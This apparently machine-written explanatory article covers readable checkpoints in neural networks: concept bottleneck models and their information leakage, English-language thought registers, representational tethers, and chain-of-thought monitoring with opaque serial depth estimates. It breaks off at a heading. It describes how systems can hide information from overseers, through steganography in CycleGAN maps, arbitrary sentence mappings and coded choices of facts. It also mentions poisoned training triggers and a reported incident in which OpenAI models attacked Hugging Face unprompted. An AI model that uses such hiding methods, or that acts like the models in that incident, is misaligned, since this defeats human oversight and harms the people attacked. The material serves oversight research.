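# Readable checkpoints of what learned systems compute, and why they can fail on adversarial data

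## What a readable checkpoint is and what it is for

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Nearly all current examples are neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots and software agents. Between input and output, such a system goes through many intermediate states, which are lists of numbers that mean nothing to a person looking at them. A readable checkpoint is a point in the computation where a person can read what the system has worked out so far. Researchers who propose such checkpoints as a safety measure want an overseer to notice a mistake or a harmful plan in time to stop it.

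A designer can create a readable checkpoint by building the system so that its computation has to go through a state that people understand. Alternatively, an engineer can attach a second program to an existing network to translate its states into terms people understand. Both methods can work well on ordinary data and still fail on data from someone who wants the reading to mislead.

### From input to output

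Write x for the input and y for the output. A simple neural network with n layers applies n functions, one after another:

h₁ = f₁(x), h₂ = f₂(h₁), …, y = fₙ(hₙ₋₁)

or, drawn as a chain, x → h₁ → h₂ → … → y. Each h is an internal state. Other names for it are "latent representation" and "activation"; the course notes in the University of Notre Dame's *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024) use "activation vector". The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* describes what happens in a single layer: it multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, for example one that replaces every negative value with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good.

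A small example from that chapter shows how readability gets lost. The task has three yes-or-no inputs, a, b and c, and the correct answer is b if a is true and c if a is false. A person can solve it with two hidden numbers by choosing weights so that the first is 1 only when a and b are both true, and the second is 1 only when a is false and c is true. The input a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 then gives the state (1, 0), which anyone who knows the design can read. The chapter also trains a network of the same shape on the same task. That network is accurate to within 1%, but it turns the same input into roughly (5.21, 3.79), and neither number matches a condition a person would think to name. Another training run can produce quite different weights. Larger networks are far harder to explain. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, put the size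 of the first few layers of one image classifier, Inception v3, at a few million numbers.

Internal states are hard to read for reasons besides their size. Alain and Bengio point out that the training objective applies directly only to the last layer, so any convenient order in the earlier states is a by-product. Language models also have to represent far more concepts than a state has numbers. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) explains that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible states, and that these directions are only nearly perpendicular. A space of d dimensions has room for only d exactly perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. As a result, a single number in the state, or neuron, helps represent many concepts at once. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022),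 a survey of more than 300 works, lists such neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, as a hazard for anyone who tries to interpret a network piece by piece.

A network's internal state may well contain information that a person cannot read in its raw form. Alain and Bengio print a photograph of a lion both as a page of raw computer code and as a picture. The code contains more information, but only the picture lets a person recognize the lion quickly. A decoder is any function that turns an internal state into something a person can read, such as a label, an image or a sentence. It cannot recover information the network has discarded, since a later state never holds more information about the input than an earlier one. An overseer should therefore look at a customer's photo to find out what is in it, and read the state to find out how the system has interpreted the photo.

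### A refund assistant

Yang gives the example of a customer-service system that handles a refund request. The refund amount is a checkpoint that someone can inspect and change. Yang puts a checkpoint there because the amount is high-stakes for the company.

Suppose a customer bought an electric toothbrush for $30 as part of a $300 order, and reports that it is rusty, attaching a photo. The input x consists of the message, the photo and the order record. Some states along the chain encode which item the complaint is about, what is wrong with it and how much the company owes. The output y is an instruction to pay. If the assistant mistakes the order total for the price of the toothbrush, the amount owed will be $300. An overseer who sees that figure next to the order record can replace it with $30 and let the remaining steps run.

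A check of the final output may come too late, because an agent's output is an action. Once an agent has sent a payment, the company can only try to get the money back. Chatbots that only answer questions have already caused a milder version of this problem. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes chatbots that fill gaps with invented answers resembling company policy, and businesses that end up paying for them. Air Canada, for example, was held responsible for a discount rule that its chatbot had made up.

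The company could instead hold every payment instruction until somebody approves it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation before any irreversible, ambiguous or unusual step, and accepts logging with a later check for low-risk steps. Requiring approval would stop a plain overpayment but would help less in finding its cause. As Yang argues, a check on finished output can reject a bad result but cannot trace it to the part of the computation that produced it, so the overseer does not learn whether the assistant misread the price, misjudged the damage or applied the wrong policy. Some errors would also be approved, since a $30 refund looks normal even if the assistant classed the toothbrush as undamaged and approved the claim anyway.

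Oversight requires being able to act on what a system shows as well as read it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) requires that the person in charge have some understanding of the system and some power to intervene in its decisions, overwrite them or undo them. If the refund amount appears on a screen but nobody can act on it before payment, the company gets a better record of its mistakes without reducing their number.

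### The other meaning of "checkpoint"

Machine-learning engineers mostly use "checkpoint" to mean a copy of a model's weights saved during training. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) uses the word this way when it compares checkpoints of two language models, OLMo and GPT-OSS, from successive training steps. "Saved model" is a clearer name. A saved model contains the functions f₁ to fₙ, which apply to every possible input, so someone who has a saved model of the refund assistant does not yet know what it will pay a particular customer. A readable checkpoint concerns the states that arise from one particular input.

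### Built-in checkpoints and added readings

A built-in checkpoint is a readable state that the computation must pass through. If c is that state, the chain becomes x → h₁ → c → h₃ → y. Yang's definition requires the rest of the computation to depend on c, so a change to c necessarily affects what follows. In the refund assistant, the payment step reads the amount field, so if an overseer changes 300 to 30, the customer receives $30. *Interpretable Context Methodology* (2026) describes a very simple version, a production pipeline in which every intermediate output is a readable file.

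A built-in checkpoint ensures that the system uses the value people read, but not that the value is correct or that anyone can follow how it was produced. In Yang's wider proposal, which joins neural networks to symbolic components, an opaque network still fills in each field. The guarantee is also weaker if later steps can get the same information another way. If the payment step can read the customer's message as well as the amount field, the field only partly determines the payment.

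An added reading leaves the chain unchanged. A decoder D takes a state hₖ and produces a description r = D(hₖ), while the network goes on computing y from hₖ as before. Alain and Bengio compare their decoders, small classifiers called probes, to thermometers placed at many points in the network, and they made sure that measuring never influenced the model. If such a decoder shows 300 on the overseer's screen, the overseer can halt the assistant, but changing the figure to 30 will not alter the payment.

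The great advantage of added readings is that they work on existing systems. Anyone with access to the internal states can train a decoder, and the system keeps all its abilities. But the reading is only as good as the decoder, and Yang objects that the decoder's errors get mixed up with facts about the system. Even a correct reading may describe information that the system contains but never uses.

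This distinction is close to the one Räuker and colleagues draw between intrinsic methods, which train a network to be easier to interpret, and post hoc methods, which engineers apply after training. The two distinctions differ in some cases. For example, a developer may train a network to have tidy states and then read them with a decoder that plays no part in the computation. This method is intrinsic, even though the reading is added.

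Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read this text without a decoder, and the model also takes it as input, so later steps can depend on it. But they need not depend on it in the way the words suggest. Yang cites several experiments in which the written steps did not reflect the internal computation. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes a growing line of work that moves intermediate reasoning out of text and into a small number of continuous states to make it more efficient. An overseer of such a system needs a decoder to read anything between the question and the answer.

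### Three ways in which data can be adversarial

An adversarial source is anyone or anything that chooses the inputs, the training data or the training pressure in a way that makes readings misleading. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, treats manipulating inputs and manipulating training data as separate kinds of attack because they happen at different stages of a system's life.

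**People can choose inputs to deceive a system.** Vassilev and colleagues recount how altered images have caused vision systems to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Lu's *China consumers use AI to alter product photos, claim refunds* reports that online sellers received refund requests with AI-generated pictures of damaged goods around the Double 11 shopping festival in November. One buyer sent a picture of a rusty electric toothbrush, and others had asked an AI tool to make fresh fruit look mouldy. An automatically written entry in the OECD's *AI-Generated Images Enable Sophisticated Refund Fraud on Vinted and E-Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes similar claims on Vinted, Amazon and Fnac.

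A fake photo like this deceives the assistant, but the reading may still be accurate. The internal state encodes rust, the decoder outputs rust, and the overseer sees a normal amount with a normal reason. The harder problem for readable checkpoints is an input that makes the reading differ from the state, so that the decoder outputs a routine claim while the state leads to something else. Good results on ordinary customers give little assurance here because, as Räuker and colleagues note, test sets typically leave out adversarial inputs.

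A person who can slip examples into the assistant's training data may teach it to treat claims with a certain feature as routine. The assistant will then behave normally until that feature appears. Reading the assistant's internal states can help detect this. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* cites work by Ramjee on a model with a similar hidden trigger, in which probes on the internal states detected misaligned reasoning even when the output appeared aligned. But decoders also learn from data, so anyone who can tamper with a decoder's training examples can corrupt its reports.

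Readings can become misleading without an outside attacker if training rewards a system for how its readings look. For example, a company might deduct points from its assistant during training whenever a reading mentions a doubtful claim. The assistant can then improve its score either by no longer approving doubtful claims or by still approving them, but with internal states that the decoder producing the readings no longer recognises as doubtful. Both changes earn the same score. Alain and Bengio's probes avoid this problem because no training signal passes from the probe back to the network.

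Training with a reader in mind can also be useful. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) trained a model to make chosen content in its states easier to decode. In a single test scenario, the share of that content that a monitor could verify rose from 37% to 100%. That training rewarded states that a decoder could read accurately, whatever they contained, whereas the refund company in the example above rewards readings that look innocent.

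### Two questions about any reading

Two questions about a reading are whether it accurately describes the internal state and whether the system's later behaviour depends on what it describes. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain from a model's internal computation to its written reasoning, then to an outside monitor and, for an agent, to action. It finds that each link has its own limits.

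A good answer to one question does not settle the other. A decoder might correctly read the toothbrush's price, $30, from the system's state, while the payment step uses the order total and sends $300. Or the payment might depend on a number labelled "damage" that tracks how angry the customer's message sounds. An overseer who lowers that number will lower the refund and still believe that the assistant uses the photo.

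## Systems built so that their intermediate results are readable

The readable state in a built-in checkpoint can be a short list of named features, a few sentences of English or a set of logical symbols. Researchers have built many systems whose computation passes through named features, and a few small symbolic systems for single tasks. The proposals for systems that keep their memory in English, or that use symbols broad enough for a general-purpose AI, do not include a working example. In all of these designs, an easily read state can still carry information that its readers do not notice.

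### Named concepts in the middle of a network

A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of named concepts from its input and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived this older idea for modern neural networks. One of the paper's models grades arthritis in knee x-rays. Its first part, g, turns the x-ray x into ten scores for features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Its second part, f, turns these scores into a severity grade. The whole model is f(g(x)), so the x-ray can affect the grade only through the ten scores.

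To build such a model, an engineer takes an ordinary network, resizes one layer so that it has one number per concept, and adds a training penalty for each number that differs from the concept's true value. This requires training examples that experts have labelled with the concepts as well as the answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- **Independent.** The engineer trains g to predict the concepts, and separately trains f to predict the answer from the experts' own concept labels. The two parts only meet when the model is in use.
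- **Sequential.** The engineer trains g in the same way, then trains f on the scores that g produces.
- **Joint.** The engineer trains both parts together to minimise, over all examples, L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_Cⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ).

In the joint formula, L_Y measures the error in the answer, L_Cⱼ measures the error in concept j, and λ sets the weight given to the concept errors. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer has no particular meaning, and as λ becomes very large, it approaches the sequential model.

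Models that predict through concepts lose little accuracy. Koh and colleagues tested them on 36,369 x-ray examples and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The bird concepts were 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. On x-rays, where grades run from 0 to 3, the root mean square error was 0.42 for the joint and sequential models and 0.44 for both the independent model and an ordinary network. On birds, the joint model misidentified 20% of the photos and the other two bottleneck models 24%, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. The bottleneck models got the bird concepts wrong 3% of the time, while linear probes trained to recover the same concepts from an ordinary network were wrong 9% of the time. This suggests that it is better to train a model on the concepts one needs than to look for them afterwards.

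The main attraction of the design is that a person can correct its intermediate results. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change the bone spur score, and f will recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted scores with the experts' labels. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist worked with the model, however, and the bird version of the test assumed that experts never misjudge a feature they can see.

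Correction can also fail. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint x-ray model with a low λ of 0.01, replacing its concept scores with the true values slightly increased the error. During training, f had adapted to the numbers g produced, which no longer matched the concepts well, so the true values were unfamiliar input. The independent model did best once all ten concepts had been corrected, because its f had learned from true values, but without corrections it did slightly worse than the others. Making f linear also made corrections less effective, though accuracy before correction was about the same, and the researchers could not explain why. Good accuracy on concepts and answers therefore does not guarantee that corrections will work.

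A list of concepts may also leave out something the answer depends on. One remedy is to give f the input as well as the concepts, but Koh and colleagues point out that people can then no longer cleanly correct a single concept.

### What else a concept score carries

Even without a side channel, a concept score can carry more information than its name suggests. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) distinguishes hard concept labels, which are rounded to yes or no, from soft ones, which remain probabilities. A person would take both 0.71 and 0.74 to mean that there is probably a bone spur, but the second part of the model can use the difference between them in its prediction. Researchers call this "information leakage".

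Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by training knee x-ray models with only one concept. If the bottleneck worked as intended, such a model should do no better than a predictor given only the true value of that concept. That predictor's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 they achieved with all ten concepts. The value meant to describe one feature of the knee therefore contained much of the information the model used to predict arthritis.

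The independent models had errors of 0.58 to 0.79 and the sequential models 0.56 to 0.76, both close to those of the predictor that used the true concept. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only method that gives people what a concept bottleneck is meant to provide. With all ten concepts, a predictor given the true values had an error of only 0.16, while the three kinds of model had errors of 0.42 to 0.44. The concepts are therefore good enough to determine the grade, and most of the models' error comes from misreading them in the x-ray.

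Training g without any knowledge of the final task does not remove leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed this with handwritten digits. They chose two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and removed every four and five from the data. The true value of both concepts was then always "no", so a model that used the true values to predict whether a digit was odd or even would be right 50% of the time. They trained g on the two concepts alone, froze it, and trained f to predict odd or even from g's scores, which it did with 69% accuracy.

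This happens because the score for "is a four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else. Some digits look more like a four than others, so the score gives some information about which digit the image shows. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even randomly defined concepts with no meaning can capture much of the structure of the data in this way.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In a second experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent conditions were true, but the researchers gave the model only two of the conditions as concepts. Those two determine the answer when they agree, but half the time they disagree, and the answer then depends entirely on the third. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, with ties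 counting as half. Predicting from the true values of the two concepts gives an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must also have contained information about the third condition. Each score predicted that condition with an AUC of about 0.75, even though the conditions were independent.

The obvious fixes did not reliably stop the leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model a spare number for the missing condition, but training did not reliably make that number represent the condition, and the named scores still leaked information. Forcing the scores to be uncorrelated also failed, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Rounding every score to yes or no removes the difference between 0.71 and 0.74, but a modest number of rounded scores can still carry more information about the data than their names suggest.

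Leakage is also hard to notice, because it does not lower accuracy, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. Researchers have to measure it separately. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the answer, c the hard concepts, ĉ the soft scores and H the remaining uncertainty. The formula gives the amount by which the soft scores reduce uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the hard concepts. If the scores contain nothing extra, it is zero. The amount matters in practice: *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models that have similar accuracy but different leakage, and they respond differently to correction.

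A model can have a low leakage score because its computation bypasses the concepts meant to serve as a checkpoint. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs by how much more each predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does. The standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052, a probabilistic variant 0.108, and an energy-based variant called ECBM only 0.002. ECBM's concepts leak little because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from them. These figures come from a single training run per design.

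### English as the only memory

A fixed list of concepts suits arthritis grading because radiologists have already agreed on which features matter. Nobody can write such a list for a system that handles any task a user brings, so several proposals use ordinary language as the checkpoint.

Jackson's *AI Transparency* proposes a system that works in steps and stores its latest thoughts in English in small memories called "thought registers". At each step, a neural network reads the registers, computes, and writes new text into them. Nothing else carries over to the next step. The proposal requires that all computations and plans go through the registers, that there be only a few registers, that each hold only a few kilobits, and that people be able to read everything in them. At eight bits per letter, three kilobits hold fewer than 400 letters, or a short paragraph.

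Jackson argues for safety by analogy with people. Suppose you could read someone's thoughts faster than they think, and stop them by pressing a button. If they wanted to harm you, they would first have to form the wish, consider rushing at you, realise that you are too close to the button, and look for a way to lure you away from it. People cannot work out a complicated plan in a single moment, so you would see the wish long before they had a plan. Jackson proposes training an AI to need several steps before it acts, so that the same would be true of it, and thinks a good team could build a reasonably capable version within a year, starting from an existing language model. The essay does not describe any attempt to build one.

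The essay discusses three possible problems. The system would probably perform worse than an unrestricted one. Training could turn the text into gibberish, which Jackson would prevent by penalizing unreadable language. The text could also acquire a second meaning that only the system uses. Jackson considers this unlikely, arguing that developers would choose a training process that gives no incentive for it. The essay still concludes that deception would no longer be possible, a much stronger claim than its list of problems supports.

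A commenter replied that a penalty for unreadable language might not be enough, because the system could learn an arbitrary mapping between meanings and sentences. For example, a system might be allowed to write only "the door is open", "the door is closed" or "I don't know". These sentences can be matched to the three situations they describe in six ways, and the system works equally well with any of them, as long as it reads its notes the same way it writes them. Only one matching gives the sentences their English meanings, and a check for readable sentences cannot identify it, because all three sentences are readable whichever matching the system uses.

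A system can also hide information in sentences that read normally. If a paragraph has 20 places where either of two words would do equally well, the choice of words can carry any of about a million messages without changing what a person understands. Jackson's limit on memory may even encourage this, because a system with a small register will do better on its tasks if it finds extra room in its wording, and training will reinforce whatever improves the result.

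### Tying a system's states to human meaning

Representational tethers are a proposed way to solve the problem of arbitrary mappings by training the system's states to be expressible in human terms. One translator turns an internal state h into a human representation, such as a piece of text, and a second turns that representation back into a state h′. Training penalises the distance between h and h′, which measures whether the translation preserved the content (adequacy), and the difference between the translation and genuine human examples, which measures whether it looks natural (fluency). The penalties also act on the system itself, which pushes it towards states that translate well.

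In one version, the system has to continue from h′ instead of h, which makes the translation a built-in checkpoint because anything the text fails to preserve is lost. Without that step, the text is only a description produced alongside the computation. The proposal also discusses using recordings of human brain activity as the human representation, but favours written language as far more realistic. It reports no experiments.

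The paper raises the possibility that the translators swap "red" and "blue" throughout. Every sentence would still be good English, and the second translator would undo the swap, so adequacy would be perfect. The paper replies that red and blue have different associations, so the system would eventually produce unnatural text, such as by always writing about blue roses on Valentine's Day. A code that stayed natural in every context would have to match human concepts very closely. This is a reasonable reply to a code that replaces the ordinary meaning of the words, but it doesn't address one that keeps the ordinary meaning and adds something to it.

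An image translation system had already developed such a code. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) studied CycleGAN, a method that trains two networks to translate between two kinds of image, using about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. Network F turns a photo x into a map, and network G turns a map into a photo. Training rewards maps and photos that look real, and it penalises ‖G(F(x)) − x‖, the difference between the original photo and the photo rebuilt from its map. These two objectives are essentially the fluency and adequacy of the tether proposal.

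The rebuilt photos were more accurate than the maps should have allowed. One original showed a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The map showed that area as solid grey, yet the rebuilt photo had all the dots in the right places. An ordinary map doesn't record such detail, so many different photos correspond to the same map. F had stored the missing detail in the map as faint variations between neighbouring pixels, and G had learned to reconstruct it from them.

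Chu and colleagues confirmed this by altering the maps. Fine-grained noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to see, changed the rebuilt photo almost as much as stronger noise did. Compressing the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which varies over larger areas as a map's visible features do, had little effect. So G was getting most of its information from details that people cannot see, even though the map looked good to them.

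The code arose because training required an exact reconstruction of something detailed from something simpler, without anyone designing it or attacking the system. Chu and colleagues found that G became more sensitive to faint signals as training went on, so that F and G in effect worked together. They warn developers to be careful when training several networks together on the result of the whole chain. A paragraph has far less unused room than an image, so we should not expect text to hide as much. But the same pressure exists whenever one language model describes a state in words and another has to rebuild it from that description.

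Slight noise wiped out the hidden photo, and rewording might do the same to information hidden in text. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, received a proposal of this kind among the 197 entries to its contest on how to get an AI to report what it knows (*ELK prize results*). *ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts* develops this entry, in which the system periodically has to write down its state during training. A separate program replaces the note with a paraphrase, and the system continues from that. The paraphrase will probably remove anything the system has hidden in its choice of words.

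ARC's counterexample is a system that hides information in its choice of facts. Suppose a note about a burglary has to mention the colour of the burglar's coat, which nobody can check. The system can write "grey" for one hidden message and "brown" for another. A good paraphrase keeps the colour, because it is part of the meaning, so the hidden message survives. The entry's author accepts that hidden information in apparently ordinary language is the proposal's biggest flaw. One suggested remedy is to swap notes between several separately trained systems. Their private codes would differ at first, but the author expects them to converge eventually.

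A system that has to compress its state into a note may lose so much detail that it becomes far less capable. People would then learn how the weakened system behaves, but they may learn little about how the same system behaves when it does not have to use notes.

### Training each part or training the whole

Proposals to write intermediate results in English differ in what training rewards, and this may matter more than whether people can read the text. Jared Kaplan suggested in an online comment that certain layers of a network could communicate with the next layers only in natural language. People, and AI systems trained to help them, would check that the messages were relevant and concise. Other models would paraphrase the messages, and developers would test whether changing a message had a sensible effect on what followed. Kaplan expected this to make the system much less efficient. He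 also asked how powerful the individual parts could safely be. The options ranged from parts that are each less capable than a person to a powerful system split in half by a single layer of language.

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, answered that this description covers two quite different projects. A developer can train each part to carry out a good process and hope that this leads to a good outcome, or adjust the language itself until the whole system produces good outcomes.

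Suppose one part of a system describes a knee x-ray in words, a second compares the description with medical guidelines, and a third grades the arthritis. The developer could reward the first part for writing what a careful radiologist would write, or reward all three parts when the final grade is right. With the second method, the phrase "slight narrowing on the inner side" might become more frequent in descriptions of x-rays from one hospital, because its patients tend to have worse arthritis and the third part has learned to respond to the phrase. Each message would still be readable, and a doctor might well find each of them plausible. But the doctor would not know why the system's grades are accurate, because the phrase would partly indicate which hospital the x-ray came from, not just what the x-ray shows.

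Christiano considers the first project safe but limited, much like other methods that build a large task from small steps people understand. He thinks it might still be enough if developers show restraint. He regards the second as dangerous by default. Kaplan had worried in a comment that harmful behaviour might emerge from a large system even though each step made sense. Christiano objects to the word "emerge" because, if training adjusts the messages to improve their results, it produces the bad behaviour directly. He sees a range of possibilities between the two projects, and would rather start with a process people understand and carefully add parts they do not than start with an opaque system and add controls such as paraphrasing or smaller parts, which seems "pretty scary" to him.

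This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but concept bottleneck models offer some small-scale support. Joint training rewards accuracy on the final grade, and it produced the single-concept models whose scores carried far more information than the concept itself. Independent training trains each part on its own task, and it kept those models close to what can be predicted from the true concept. The digit experiment shows that training the first part properly is not enough. Mahinpei and colleagues trained g only to recognise fours and fives, but f still used extra information in g's scores because they had trained it on those scores. Christiano's first project would require the part that reads the messages to respond only to what they mean.

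Jackson's registers and the representational tethers are closer to the second project. In each case, the system learns to perform a task well while separate penalties keep its language readable. If Christiano is right, stronger penalties will help only to the extent that they also help people understand why the system succeeds.

### Several checkpoints and a vocabulary of symbols

Yang approaches the problem through a system's architecture rather than its training. Yang calls a system "generatively interpretable" if its computation exposes intermediate checkpoints that people can understand without a separate tool to interpret them, and if the later computation depends on those checkpoints. The first condition excludes a layer whose mathematical role is clear but whose numbers correspond to no human concept.

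To compare this with other approaches, Yang sorts systems by when and where people can read them:

| Where people can read the system | When they can read it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | Before it runs | Decision trees, rule-based systems |
| At several interior points | While it runs | Neuro-symbolic models |
| At one interior point | While it runs | Concept bottleneck models |
| At the input and output only | While it runs | Ordinary language models, including their chains of thought |
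| Outside the system | After it has run | Probes and other separate decoders |

Neuro-symbolic models combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Yang argues that their place in the table is the least demanding one that allows proper oversight of a large language model. Readings that arrive after a run come too late to stop it. A single checkpoint shows only one of a computation's many stages, so an overseer who finds a wrong refund amount cannot tell which earlier step went wrong. Making every stage readable would be better for oversight but would restrict the network too much, because it could no longer use nearly perpendicular directions to represent far more concepts than there are numbers in its states.

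Yang argues that one checkpoint is not enough, citing an experiment on language models and a mathematical result that any efficiently computable function can be broken down into a graph of simple steps. The mathematical result does not show that a trained network follows such a breakdown, or that people would have names for the steps, so although it supports having several checkpoints, it gives little guidance on where to put them.

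The two conditions also do not rule out leakage. In a jointly trained x-ray model, the grade depends by construction on a score labelled "bone spurs", but that score may carry other information about the knee. Symbols reduce this risk because they are discrete, so the model cannot encode extra information in the difference between 0.71 and 0.74, but the results on rounded concepts show that they do not remove it. More checkpoints would help an overseer find an error only if each one represents what its label describes.

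Some systems of this kind exist for narrow tasks. Yang's main example is NLProlog, which answers questions by building a proof from named logical relations. Each step of the proof is readable, but within it a neural network determines whether two expressions are similar enough to match. Existing models mostly follow a fixed sequence of steps that suits one task, and Yang knows of no general pattern for combining logical and neural components. It is also unclear which knowledge should go into which component. Recognizing near-synonyms suits a neural network because similarity is a matter of degree, whereas whether a formal expression follows its syntax is a yes-or-no question.

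A general-purpose system would also need symbols for everything it might have to reason about. Experts can write them for a closed field such as theorem proving. The Cyc project began trying to do something similar for general knowledge in the 1980s, and Yang treats its history as evidence that people cannot write such a system by hand. Yang hopes instead to use methods that learn from data to align and merge the many symbolic systems that different fields already have, and describes this as work in progress. For now, symbolic checkpoints are practical mainly where experts can list the relevant concepts in advance, as radiologists have done for arthritic knees.

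## How often a system must be read, and what it can do in between

An overseer who can read a system only at certain points cannot see what it computes between them. For this reason, Jackson's proposal makes a system take several steps before it acts, and Yang asks for several checkpoints. If the refund assistant shows its work only once, just before it pays, it can misread the order, pick the wrong policy and settle on $300 before anyone can check its work. How much a system can compute between checkpoints depends on its design, and researchers now have rough estimates for language models.

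### Written reasoning as a checkpoint

The most widely used readable checkpoint is the chain of thought that reasoning models write before they answer. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it runs the text so far through all its layers once (a "forward pass") and adds the result to the text. The checkpoints in a chain of thought are therefore only one forward pass apart.

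A monitor, usually another language model, can read this text and flag anything suspicious, so that the developer can block an action or have a person review it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The text also helps investigators after an incident. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. A policy expert cited in Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (2026) said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

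In 2025, a large group of researchers published a joint statement supporting this kind of monitoring. They argued that developers usually reward only a model's final answer, so its reasoning may reveal an intention that training has taught it to keep out of its answers. They also argued that models have to "think out loud" to do hard tasks.

### Why long computations have to pass through the text

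The second argument rests on how information moves through a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. Each layer can use what the layers below it computed for the current token and for earlier ones. But a late layer's results can reach an early layer only through the token that the model writes, which enters the first layer on the next pass. So although a transformer can do an enormous number of computations at once in a single pass, it can do only a limited number of steps that each need the result of the one before. A longer chain of steps has to go through the text.

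Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah turn this argument into a measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). They break a network down into simple operations on one or two numbers each. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of such operations between readable points, where operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a computer can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

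A network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output has a depth of at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by weights and applies a nonlinear function, which takes 2 steps. The second multiplies, adds four numbers in pairs and applies the function, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The output layer multiplies and adds, which takes 1 + 2 = 3.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues used the same method to calculate that the depth of Google's Gemma 3 models is at most 4,490 for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. The formula for the largest is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text, so doubling the text's length adds only 20 steps.

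Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximation for standard transformers, using a slightly different set of basic operations:

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the number of values in an internal state, S is the length of the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers and 4,096 values in each internal state has a depth of about 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920 on a text of 131,072 tokens. Sheffield and colleagues found no openly available reasoning model with a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown slowly because developers have mostly had models write longer reasoning rather than adding many more layers.

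We have theoretical reasons to expect shallow networks to be bad at some tasks. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve certain problems that a computer can solve step by step, including a standard form of planning under uncertainty. But these results concern what happens as problems grow, so we can't use them to determine which plans a particular model with a depth of 11,662 can make in one pass.

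The measure also depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count written reasoning as readable if the model first learned its tokens from material people understand and developers have not since repurposed them for another kind of data. Text that becomes garbled during ordinary training still counts. They chose this rule so that a developer can calculate the depth before training a model. A low depth therefore means that long reasoning has to pass through the text, but people may still be unable to follow it.

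### How much information a token carries

A token carries much less information than an internal state. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most log₂ 131,072 = 17 bits. A state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each takes up 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, or about 3,855 tokens' worth.

Both figures are upper limits, so comparing them shows how much information a token and a network's states could hold rather than how much meaning they contain. A token carries 17 bits only if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, but the next word in ordinary text is often easy to guess. A network is also unlikely to make good use of every bit in its states.

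A transformer keeps more than the 17 bits in each token it writes. Later passes can also use the internal states computed for earlier tokens, which nobody reads. The text limits how long a chain of reasoning can get without becoming visible, but it doesn't limit how much unread information the model keeps. The refund assistant's notes might never mention that the customer sounds angry, while the states computed from the message still record it and affect the payment. In Jackson's proposal, by contrast, only the text in the registers survives from one step to the next.

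### What models can do without writing anything

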